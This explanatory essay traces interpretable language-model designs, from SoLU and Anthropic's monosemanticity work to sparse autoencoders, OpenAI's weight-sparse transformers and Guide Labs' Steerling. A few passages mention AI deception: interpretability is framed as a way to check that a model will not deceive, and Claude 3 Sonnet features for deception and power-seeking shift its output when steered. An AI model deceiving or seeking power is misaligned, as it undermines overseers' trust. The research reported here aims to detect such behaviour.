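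However, the researchers did not think authority or enthusiasm would be enough to get a design adopted. They noted in a footnote that anyone can make a model interpretable if performance does not matter, for example by replacing it with a linear regression. A small loss of performance might be worth a major gain in interpretability. But the largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train, and a company that adopted a less efficient design would have to spend millions more to get an equally capable model. They thought this would be "a tough sell, even if the interpretability improvements were dramatic".

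The footnote makes a prediction about companies in general and does not mention any that had refused. It is still revealing, because Amodei, who helped draft it, ran a company that trained large models. If he expected other executives to balk at the cost, he presumably felt some of the same pressure himself. Putting an interpretability researcher in charge of a company would not remove that pressure as long as competitors kept using cheaper designs. This fits a broader version of the organisational explanation, in which competition limits what even sympathetic executives can do.

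The same pressure may have affected the research. Elhage and colleagues wanted a design that companies might adopt, so they used the version with the LayerNorm for most of their experiments instead of the purer version without it, even though the LayerNorm probably let superposition back in. Commercial considerations were not the only factor, though. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) later explained in *Towards Monosemanticity* that Anthropic's researchers would have welcomed a much less efficient model for research if it had been truly monosemantic.

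### Why SoLU did not become a known standard

SoLU with the LayerNorm matched ordinary models in performance and barely slowed training, so the "tough sell" argument does not explain what happened to it. If researchers' lack of authority were the main obstacle to interpretable designs, SoLU should have been easier to adopt than almost any other, at least at Anthropic.

Anthropic's researchers had been able to train the models they wanted, and scientific reasons alone could explain why the company lost interest. The benefit was much smaller in the largest model, some features may have become harder to find, and the researchers stopped trusting the measure that had shown the benefit. Even complete success would have left a lot to do. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a model like GPT-3 has millions of neurons, so a person could understand each one and still not understand the model as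 a whole. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not produce a fully monosemantic language model.

Other companies had less reason to try SoLU. It did not improve performance, and the published tests compared it with an older type of architecture. Many newer models use SwiGLU, an activation function that multiplies two signals together, and the SoLU experiments do not show that SoLU would perform as well. A developer would have risked worse performance for more readable neurons, which the people choosing the architecture had no particular reason to value. The organisational explanation is therefore more plausible at these companies.

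SwiGLU also makes individual neurons harder to study. Each neuron has two signals, either of which can be positive or negative, and the four combinations can have very different functions. *GLUScope* (2026) describes a tool that shows researchers example text for each combination. As usual, interpretability researchers were adapting to an activation function that developers had already adopted.

SoLU remained in use as a research tool. Nanda trained small SoLU models alongside GeLU ones so that other researchers could compare them, and the software library TransformerLens still includes the function. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tested an automated method for explaining neurons on a six-layer SoLU model because its neurons were easier to interpret. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises such a method for working only on SoLU transformers, which it calls uncommon. *Exploring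 Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) adapted SoLU for small image-recognition networks.

Anthropic released Claude to the public the year after the paper, and it appears not to have said publicly whether any Claude model used SoLU, or whether it considered SoLU for Claude and rejected it. It could have used SoLU in an early model and dropped it later, or never tried it in a product. The lack of a known commercial model with SoLU is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's leaders overruled its interpretability researchers, especially since one of those leaders had helped to judge the neurons.

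Sparse autoencoders, which work on models that have already been trained, also reduced the need for a special activation function. In a later addition to his list, Nanda wrote that the autoencoders had substantially changed which problems in this area were worth working on.

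## Why Anthropic stopped trying to train models without superposition (2023)

When Anthropic's researchers designed SoLU, they guessed that preventing superposition would be easier than untangling it afterwards. By October 2023 they believed the opposite, though not mainly because a more interpretable model would be too expensive to sell.

### Three strategies

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition. Researchers could train models without it. They could work out which directions in an ordinary trained model's activations represent which features. Or they could combine the two by training a model whose superposition is milder or easier to untangle and then decomposing it.

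All three aim for a complete list of a model's features. With such a list, researchers could begin to argue that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, because they could check what it represents instead of only testing how it behaves.

Elhage and colleagues thought that any of the strategies could work if the model didn't need to be competitive. The first was easy in their toy networks. They suggested adding a term to the loss that penalizes the total activation of the hidden layer. The network then drops features that aren't worth the penalty, and the superposition disappears, but the loss goes up. They expected that something similar could be done in a real language model, but that performance would drop a lot because language models learn about so many rare things. They gave themselves as an example. Language models had learned about several of them, even though each presumably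 came up less than once in a million tokens.

They also briefly tried adversarial training, in which the network is trained on inputs altered to make it fail. This reduced superposition, but to remove it entirely they had to make alterations 80% as large as the input, which they considered unreasonable.

Encouragingly, superposition appeared abruptly in the toy networks as features became rarer, so there might be conditions under which any given model has none. Such a model could be valuable even if it performed badly. Researchers studying an ordinary model have no list of its true features to check their findings against. A model with one feature per neuron could provide that list, and they could use it to study how superposition works in other models.

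The second strategy doesn't affect the model's performance but makes the analysis harder. Researchers have to decide how many features to look for without knowing how many there are. For a large model, they might start with a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and try to decompose it into a thousand times as many features as neurons. Interference between features somewhat discourages superposition during training, but researchers who decompose a finished model can't use that pressure and have to deal with whatever superposition remains.

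### Monosemantic neurons in toy models

Later in 2022, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger reported in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that the first strategy might not reduce a model's performance. Nicholas Schiefer had worked on the toy models of superposition, and Adam Jermyn later became a main contributor to Anthropic's 2023 paper.

The researchers created artificial data with 512 features, each of which appeared in one example out of 64, so a typical example contained about eight. A fixed random projection compressed each example into 64 numbers, and a small network with 1,024 neurons tried to recover the original features. Since the researchers had invented the features, they could check which ones each neuron responded to. They generally called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

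Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training) reached the same loss but differed greatly in how their neurons represented features. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had one dedicated neuron, and another five each had two. Training could therefore produce a readable or an unreadable network, and minimizing the loss didn't favor either one.

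The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum of inputs before applying the activation function. A negative bias works as a threshold, so the neuron responds only to strong signals and filters out weak ones, which are probably interference from other features.

Jermyn and his coauthors therefore started every bias at around −1. No neuron fires at that setting, so the neurons get no gradient to learn from. The researchers made the biases drift slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire, then switched the drift off for the second half of training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before. Exactly 65 neurons in each network stayed polysemantic. As far as the researchers could tell, these mostly raised every output slightly, to allow for the chance that a weak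 signal was real.

The more monosemantic networks did better than ordinary ones only when they had more neurons than features. With between 256 and 512 neurons for the 512 features, they did slightly worse. If the superposition hypothesis is right, language models have fewer neurons than features. Adding neurons also requires more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing connections at random, but removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that an ordinary network did better with the same computation.

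The method also needed careful tuning. On a second task, which involved computing absolute values, a negative starting bias often wasn't enough, and the researchers had to slow the drift or raise the learning rate as well. They tried SoLU too, but those networks behaved so differently that the researchers stopped without a clear result.

The finding that readable solutions had the same loss as less readable ones did not hold up well. According to Bricken and colleagues, later work on more realistic tasks suggested that the equal losses were peculiar to the original task.

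### One active neuron at a time

Anthropic's researchers tried to remove superposition from language models by making their activations sparse, so that few neurons were active at once. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so features could not overlap.

Superposition went away, but many neurons still responded to several unrelated things. Brian Chen, who ran these experiments, then came up with a small example that explains why.

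A hypothetical model has one neuron, which is either on or off. The text has four possible features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, all four are equally common, and each determines the next token. Information about which feature is present would allow perfect prediction, but the model's prediction can depend only on whether its neuron is on.

Training a language model minimizes its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, ln 2 (about 0.69) if it is one half, and ln 3 (about 1.10) if it is one third.

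If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and splits its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though a single neuron leaves no room for superposition.

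The result depends on the type of loss. Squared error, which Jermyn and his coauthors used, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones. In Chen's example, it produces a tie:

| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A tie like this would help explain why the toy networks could be readable or unreadable at the same loss. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that squared error can even favour monosemantic neurons, depending on how important each feature is. But language models aren't trained on squared error, so they concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic.

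The preference for polysemantic neurons also depends on how common the features are. An on-off neuron conveys the most information when it fires half the time. If A were present half the time and the other three features shared the rest equally, firing on A alone would be best, with a loss of about 0.55, compared with 0.61 for firing on both A and B. But few features of language are nearly that common. A neuron that fired only for a feature found once in a million tokens would contribute very little, so the problem is probably worse in a real model than in the example.

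### What the argument leaves open

Bricken and colleagues called the architectural approach "more fundamentally non-viable" than they had expected, but their argument shows only that models with sparse activations will not be fully monosemantic when trained on cross-entropy alone.

The strength of the experimental evidence is also hard to judge, because their discussion of the experiments omits the size of the models and the share of neurons that remained polysemantic. Other researchers can therefore check the worked example but not the result it is meant to explain.

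Allowing only one active neuron is also an extreme constraint, because a layer with 1,000 neurons can then distinguish only 1,000 kinds of input. If a word is German, part of a list and about music, one neuron has to represent that whole combination or leave something out. The constraint therefore rules out superposition but creates another pressure for single neurons to represent several things. A network with 20 active neurons would have less of this problem but could start using superposition again. Anthropic's researchers also tried several less extreme forms of sparsity, but they describe only the extreme case in any detail.

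Other work supports their broader point that removing superposition may not be enough. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can come to respond to unrelated things. In the simplest, a network stores two features in two neurons without interference, but neither feature lines up with a single neuron, so each neuron responds to both. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, from noise or from the penalties researchers use to encourage sparsity.

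A partial improvement may still be possible. SoLU had already increased the share of neurons that passed Anthropic's test in smaller models, though it may have made other features harder to find. Researchers could also add a penalty for sharing neurons to the training objective. In Chen's example, the polysemantic neuron lowers the loss by about 0.13, so a penalty larger than that would make the monosemantic one preferable. Such a penalty would be hard to write for a language model, because the training program would have to detect shared neurons, and nobody has a list of the model's true features to check against.

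In 2022, Elhage and colleagues also raised the possibility of using a mixture of experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested this on toy networks with 100 features in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025). They compared an ordinary 20-dimensional network with networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Superposition decreased as the number of experts grew. The ordinary network had a consistently lower loss, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, but the gap narrowed with more experts. These results are encouraging, but they don't answer Anthropic's objection, because the researchers trained the networks on squared error and measured whether features interfered with each other, not whether each had its own neuron.

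Anthropic's argument also does not cover sparse weights, which limit the connections between neurons instead of the number of neurons active at once. OpenAI trained models with sparse weights in 2025, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that the parts responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, which they could not do in ordinary models.

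These gaps matter less to the choice between the organisational and scientific explanations than the loss of performance Anthropic's researchers were willing to accept. They expected a monosemantic model to perform much worse than an ordinary one, perhaps too badly for practical use, but they spent a significant amount of time trying to build one because they thought it would have been "very useful for research". They did not need agreement from the people who chose Claude's architecture, and a colleague built infrastructure that made it easier to experiment with sparse designs. They gave up because the neurons were still hard to interpret.

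This is strong evidence for the scientific explanation, at least at Anthropic. If the team's main obstacle had been its lack of authority over commercial models, it would have had no reason to abandon a design it wanted only for research.

Authority could still have affected how much improvement the researchers required. If they wanted a research model to serve as an answer key, one with only half its neurons readable would have been disappointing, but a company that wanted to audit its own product might have been glad of it. Researchers who expected to influence the next Claude might have spent longer on partial improvements. There is no direct evidence of this, and the problems with SoLU gave them a good scientific reason to be wary of partial improvements anyway.

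### The turn to sparse autoencoders

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reported that informal experiments had persuaded the interpretability team that superposition had no very easy solution. The team was now concentrating on the second strategy, decomposing the activations of ordinary trained models, though it was not yet confident in this either. Some decompositions looked meaningful, but the researchers could not tell whether they had found the model's real features or "a convenient lens" that showed some features and hid others. They also found sparse autoencoders fragile and sensitive to their training settings.

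Bricken and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders over older decomposition methods partly because autoencoders could handle very large datasets. Autoencoders also do roughly the kind of computation that a layer of a language model does, so they seemed less likely to extract features that the model itself could not use. Chen's objection does not apply to these autoencoders, because they are trained on squared error. Bricken and colleagues credited an outside group with focusing on the method first, while Anthropic was still trying several approaches. That group's choice is some evidence that the method appealed to researchers for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's internal politics.

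The October 2023 paper applied the method to about the smallest model that Anthropic's researchers could not already understand, a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion examples of the layer's activity and focused on one that split this activity into 4,096 features. Many of these were much easier to interpret than the neurons, such as one for Arabic script. Neel Nanda, who no longer worked at Anthropic, repeated the main experiment on a similar model and got similar results. In his version, only 4% of the features corresponded closely to a single neuron and 92% were spread over more than ten, so someone studying that model one neuron at a time would have missed nearly all of them.

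Decomposing a finished model is expensive too. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder with 100 features for each neuron in a layer of 10,000 would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training one could cost more than training the original model. But the interpretability team would pay for it out of its own budget, and customers would still get the same model at the same speed. The researchers also saw a "silver lining" in that much of the remaining work would be large-scale engineering, which frontier AI companies are good at. The second strategy therefore suited a company like Anthropic, whose researchers had also come to believe in it.

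In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released to the public that March. The largest had about 34 million features. Some features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded to the same idea in several languages and in images. Others related to deception and power-seeking, and turning them up or down changed what the model wrote.

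The decomposition was far from complete, leaving up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million were in use. Templeton and colleagues also had no rigorous way to check whether the features reflected how the model computes its answers. The method's standing is still mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the features that sparse autoencoders find as much easier to interpret than neurons, but calls polysemanticity "a pervasive challenge" in the most advanced models.

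## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025)

In November 2025, interpretability researchers at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which describes small language models whose neurons have few connections because nearly all the weights are zero. They reported better results than Anthropic's researchers, who had limited how many neurons could be active at once and still found neurons with several meanings.

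A neuron in an ordinary network has thousands of incoming weights, and explaining why it fired means considering them all. OpenAI's sparse models reduce this to a few dozen connections per neuron. The researchers hoped that this would also make concepts easier to separate, because a model with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many neurons. OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), calls the project a "very ambitious bet".

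### Training and pruning

The models closely resemble GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and most have eight layers. OpenAI trained them on Python code generated by its other models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

At each training step, the optimiser adjusts the weights as usual, then the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000. A zeroed weight can return if a later adjustment makes it one of the largest. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

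The models started out dense, and the number of nonzero weights fell steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The researchers kept at least four nonzero weights for every neuron so that fewer neurons would permanently stop activating. They kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but too much worsened it.

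A finished model handles many kinds of Python code, so the researchers used a second program to isolate the part responsible for one task. This program decides which nodes to keep. A node can be a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the running total that passes between layers. The program minimises

task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

where λ is the price of keeping a node. It doesn't change the model's weights. It fixes each removed node at its average activation over the training text, so the node can no longer carry information about a particular input. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them form a circuit. The program also rescales the circuit's final predictions, and the researchers weren't sure that this step was justified in general.

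### A circuit that closes a string

Python accepts both 'hello' and "hello", but the closing quote has to match the opening one. In one of the researchers' 20 tasks, the model had to choose the right closing quote. The circuit they found for it has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which are the weights between nodes. It handles a double-quoted string in four steps:

1. The opening quote puts a signal in a channel for double quotes. A single quote would use another channel.
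2. Two neurons in the first layer read these channels. One detects a quote of either kind, and the other indicates which kind it is.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer searches the earlier tokens. It uses the first neuron's signal as the key, so it skips the words in between and finds the opening quote. It uses the second neuron's signal as the value, so it copies the type of quote to the current position.
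4. The copied signal makes a double quote the more likely next token.

The head's query, which determines what it searches for, hardly depends on the text. Replacing the query with a constant raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero did. The researchers also found that the circuit could do the task without the rest of the model, and that the model failed at the task when they removed the circuit's few edges.

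Another circuit counts brackets to determine whether the model should close one list or two. It represents the depth of nesting by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1. Two brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 200 give only 0.01, so the model should miscount in a very long list. The researchers tested this and found that it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that the two kinds of model work alike.

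The bracket circuit is harder to read in full. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the researchers left another 59 nodes with 1,217 edges out of their description. They could still explain the circuit's basic method and use it to predict a mistake.

### How well the results hold up

On average across the 20 tasks, the sparse models' circuits were 16 times smaller than those of comparable dense models. Making a model of a given size sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Larger models had a better trade-off between circuit size and prediction quality. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

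A small circuit is useful only if it reflects how the model actually works. As part of a fellowship at Anthropic, Drori repeated the experiments with models trained on simple stories in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026). The sparse models usually had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the pruning program also found circuits for things the model didn't do. In one nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

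Drori also tested sentences with two names, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. He pruned the model using only sentences that paired a man with a woman. A circuit could succeed on these by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must usually have matched the first name. Many of the pruned circuits got almost all of these same-gender sentences wrong.

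Drori blamed the pruning program, not sparse training itself. His version also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which usually gave smaller circuits but, he suspected, made them less faithful. With averages, even the "he" or "she" task took about 100 nodes. OpenAI's researchers had already acknowledged that their circuits fell short of the strictest tests of faithfulness, so the 16-fold figure is better evidence for the simplicity of sparse models than for the correctness of any particular circuit.

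*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids the pruning problem by examining weights one at a time. A language model wrote a rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from an OpenAI sparse model had a reliable rule. In the fairest comparison, between two of Drori's models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training therefore seems to help, though most weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short explanation.

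The largest uncertainty concerns scale. OpenAI's main comparison covers models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, and the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions. Barez and colleagues still call this a challenge in their 2026 survey.

### Why sparse models are expensive

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Most of a sparse model's weights are zero, but AI chips can't skip much of the computation when the zeros are in arbitrary places.

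The fastest parts of an Nvidia chip, called Tensor Cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers, up to 128 by 256 at a time. If the nonzero weights were grouped together, the chip could skip the blocks that contain only zeros. OpenAI's method allows nonzero weights anywhere, which is called unstructured sparsity. With 1 weight in 1,000 left, a block of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights on average. The chip therefore has to process nearly every block, even though 99.9% of the weights it multiplies are zero.

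The chip also has general-purpose cores that can handle the nonzero weights individually. On Nvidia's H100, these perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores, so each useful multiplication takes about 16 times as long. The researchers found the slower cores worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Tensor Cores support a more regular pattern, with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, but this at most doubles their speed.

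Training requires further computation and memory. To decide which weights to keep, the optimiser has to calculate an adjustment for every weight, including those at zero. It also stores running averages for all of them, and the model performed worse when the researchers tried to discard most of these averages. Starting from a dense model adds more computation.

Even a chip designed for sparse models would need wiring to send any weight to any arithmetic unit, which would take up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic. The researchers concluded that such models can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency.

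The current gap is probably larger than it needs to be. Many neurons in OpenAI's models were dead, and the researchers had prioritized quick experiments over rebuilding their software for speed. In Drori's tests, his code trained sparse models about three times as fast as OpenAI's. Leo Gao, the paper's lead author, later called the 100–1,000 estimate "quite pessimistic" because the team had put little effort into efficiency. He still thought the method was unlikely to match frontier training, but he thought researchers could narrow the gap a lot.

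### What a larger sparse model would cost

The researchers measured this overhead on very small models, so it could be higher or lower in larger models. The following figures apply if it stays the same.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations. The rental costs below assume that H100 chips run at 40% of their top speed and cost $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips.

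| Capability | Operations for the dense model | Operations for a sparse model | Share of a 5 × 10²⁶ run | Rental cost of the sparse run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | 6% to 60% | $44 million to $440 million |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ | 4 to 40 times | $2.8 billion to $28 billion |

The comparison in the fourth column uses roughly the largest published estimate for any training run, but the largest actual run may be bigger.

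A sparse model at GPT-4's level would therefore cost billions of dollars and be well behind current models when it was finished. Running it would be just as hard to justify, since an answer that costs a cent to generate with a dense model would cost between $1 and $10. At these costs, interpretability researchers' lack of authority does little to explain why commercial models don't use this method. This conclusion applies only to weight sparsity. An alternative based on concept modules costs much less, according to its developers.

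OpenAI's researchers had the more modest goal of building a fully interpretable model at about GPT-3's level. They thought it could help develop a general theory of how such systems think, and that its circuits would give researchers some idea of what to look for in larger models.

Authority matters much more for this project. Even the low estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ operations is close to what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. With Meta's 16,000 chips, the run would take about two months at the low estimate and about 19 months at the high one. A modern training recipe would probably reach GPT-3's level with less computation than GPT-3 used, but trial runs and failed attempts would add to the total. An interpretability team would have to ask the company's leadership for a budget the size of a frontier model's, at least by 2024 standards. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly refused much smaller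 requests from the Superalignment team.

There is no public evidence that the sparse-model team asked for such a run, and asking would have been premature because nobody had shown that the method preserves interpretability with even a hundred million nonzero weights. If researchers solved that problem and cut the extra compute to a factor of ten, the GPT-3-level run would cost about $4 million and take less than a week on the same chips. A sympathetic research manager might then be able to approve it. Improving efficiency could therefore also make the team less dependent on the company's leadership, but that work needs engineers and chips too.

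### Bridges to existing models

The researchers also wanted to use sparse models to understand dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model with the same number of layers, and connected the two with "bridges". At each layer, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back.

The researchers trained the sparse model and the bridges toward three goals besides predicting text. First, the translated activations should match the real ones. Second, if the dense model runs the first few layers and the sparse model runs the rest, the prediction should match the dense model's own. Third, the same should hold when the sparse model goes first. With four layers, there are 16 ways to assign each layer to one model or the other. To save computation, the researchers trained only on combinations that switch models once.

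They tested this on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that distinguished single from double quotes. They gave the models a double-quoted string, changed the channel's value to what it would be for a single-quoted one, and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that helped predict whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's prediction moved in the expected direction, but less strongly.

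These two successes don't show that the models use the same circuits. A bridge could find a change that has the right effect in the dense model even if the dense model normally gets its answer another way. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention connections of trained models sparse, and found that the connections in the sparse version of GPT-2 overlapped with the strongest ones in the original by only about 40–50%. The paper took this as a sign that training had reorganised the model into something simpler, as intended. But such a reorganisation would be a problem for anyone using the simpler model to explain the original.

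OpenAI's researchers proposed bridges for narrow subjects such as deception or refusals, because a sparse model that covered everything a frontier model does would be too expensive. Such bridges would be useful for a safety audit, but the team would again be studying models that other people had designed, and the sparse model would have much the same role as a sparse autoencoder.

### Cheaper methods in 2026

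Other researchers have tried to get sparse weights without training a sparse model from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each weight matrix in a trained model with the product of two sparse matrices. Each value passed between the two matrices is a unit that researchers can study and remove individually.

They applied this to all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2, then adjusted the remaining weights. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained with sparse weights from the beginning. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used for the sparse training. That doesn't include the text used to train GPT-2 itself, but a company that already has a trained model doesn't need to repeat that step.

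The comparison also used much milder sparsity than OpenAI's. About 68% of the weights were zero, leaving roughly 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 1,000. Yan and colleagues warned against assuming that each unit had one meaning or worked independently. They also applied the method to a 27-billion-parameter model, but replaced only one matrix. Like bridges, the method lets researchers study a finished model with fewer resources, but gives them no say in its design.

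*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes training larger sparse models, with about 416 million parameters, 25% to 90% of them zero. At the 75% level used for its main comparisons, about 100 million weights would be nonzero. This shows that researchers can train sparse models larger than OpenAI's, but not that models as sparse as OpenAI's stay readable at that size.

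In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) returned to sparse activations. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to predict when each would fire. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. This is better than Anthropic's experience would suggest, although children's stories contain far fewer concepts than ordinary text.

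The dense model needed an eighth as many neurons to reach that loss. Korznikov and colleagues estimated that reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. They suggested that a mixture of experts could supply the extra neurons with little extra compute, so a large version might not have to sacrifice performance. However, they had not trained such a model, and they presented their own as a testbed for interpretability methods.

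### What Gao has said since

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, suggested starting with an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and using what researchers learned from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's interpretability team. One reader replied that full understanding was probably unattainable, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person could hold all of it in mind.

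Gao has also said that the purpose of the work is not to change how models are trained. He considers it a downside that the method requires new models, but accepts it because it is the most reliable way to make the connections sparse. He would presumably prefer a technique that could do the same for an existing model.

This is better evidence for the scientific explanation than a similar remark from someone who had never tried to change a model's design. Gao had the chips to train sparse models, got encouraging results, and still wanted a method that would work on ordinary ones. His position at OpenAI may have influenced that preference, since a tool for existing models is much more useful to a team that doesn't choose the architecture. But sparse models needed at least 100 times more compute, so he would have had good reason to want such a method anyway. In its announcement, OpenAI was more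 open to changing the models themselves. It proposed extracting circuits from dense models, but also developing more efficient ways to train for interpretability, which "might be easier to put in production".

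## Companies where interpretability researchers set the training recipe (2026)

At the start-up Guide Labs, the same people research interpretability and design the company's products, whereas OpenAI's interpretability researchers trained small sparse models while other teams designed its products. In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that its researchers had designed from the start to explain its own predictions. In the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised 2026), the company's chief executive, Adebayo, argued that reverse-engineering finished models had produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people could reliably steer.

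Steerling is a version of a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates how strongly various named concepts are present, then bases its answer on those estimates. For example, a bird classifier might estimate wing colour and beak shape before naming the species. A language model must handle far more subjects than a bird classifier, so Guide Labs needed a much longer list of concepts and a huge amount of text labelled with them.

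### Labelling the training text

Guide Labs describes its labelling system, Atlas, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (June 2026). The researchers split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one with phrases such as "fishing techniques". This produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

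The labels are fairly rough. Another language model rated how well the assigned concepts fitted new passages, and the average was 2.94 out of 5. Guide Labs counted a 2 as a success because it considered missing a concept worse than including a marginal one.

The researchers also showed nine people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. The participants judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and incoherent in 17%. In a blinded comparison of 34 concepts, raters gave Atlas's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people 3.50. The names therefore seem to describe the words well, but some of the concepts may be too vague to explain much.

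The list reflects the training text, so 38% of the concepts are about science. Only eight labels are specifically about AI alignment, and a safety team would probably want many more.

### How Steerling splits a prediction

Steerling is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in hidden tokens in a text. To write, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and repeatedly fills in the one it is most confident about. Guide Labs chose this method partly because the model learns what missing information looks like, so researchers can estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a hidden token.

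The concept module sits between the last of the transformer's 32 layers and the output. In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a list of numbers, *h*, and the model multiplies it by a learned list *W*ᵧ to get a score for each possible token *y*. A higher score makes the token more likely. Steerling first writes *h* as a sum:

*h* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + *ε*

Here *k*ᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly labelled concept *i* is present, and *K*ᵢ is the direction that represents it. The *u*ⱼ and *U*ⱼ do the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which the model learns without being told what they should mean. The remainder, *ε*, is whatever the concepts leave out. Multiplying each part by *W*ᵧ splits the score in the same way:

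score(*y*) = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *W*ᵧ) + Σⱼ *u*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ · *W*ᵧ) + *ε* · *W*ᵧ

Suppose the token "court" has a score of 5. Of that, 1.6 might come from a concept for legal proceedings, 0.4 from formal tone, 2.5 from unlabelled concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to any one token, so a person can read the whole list.

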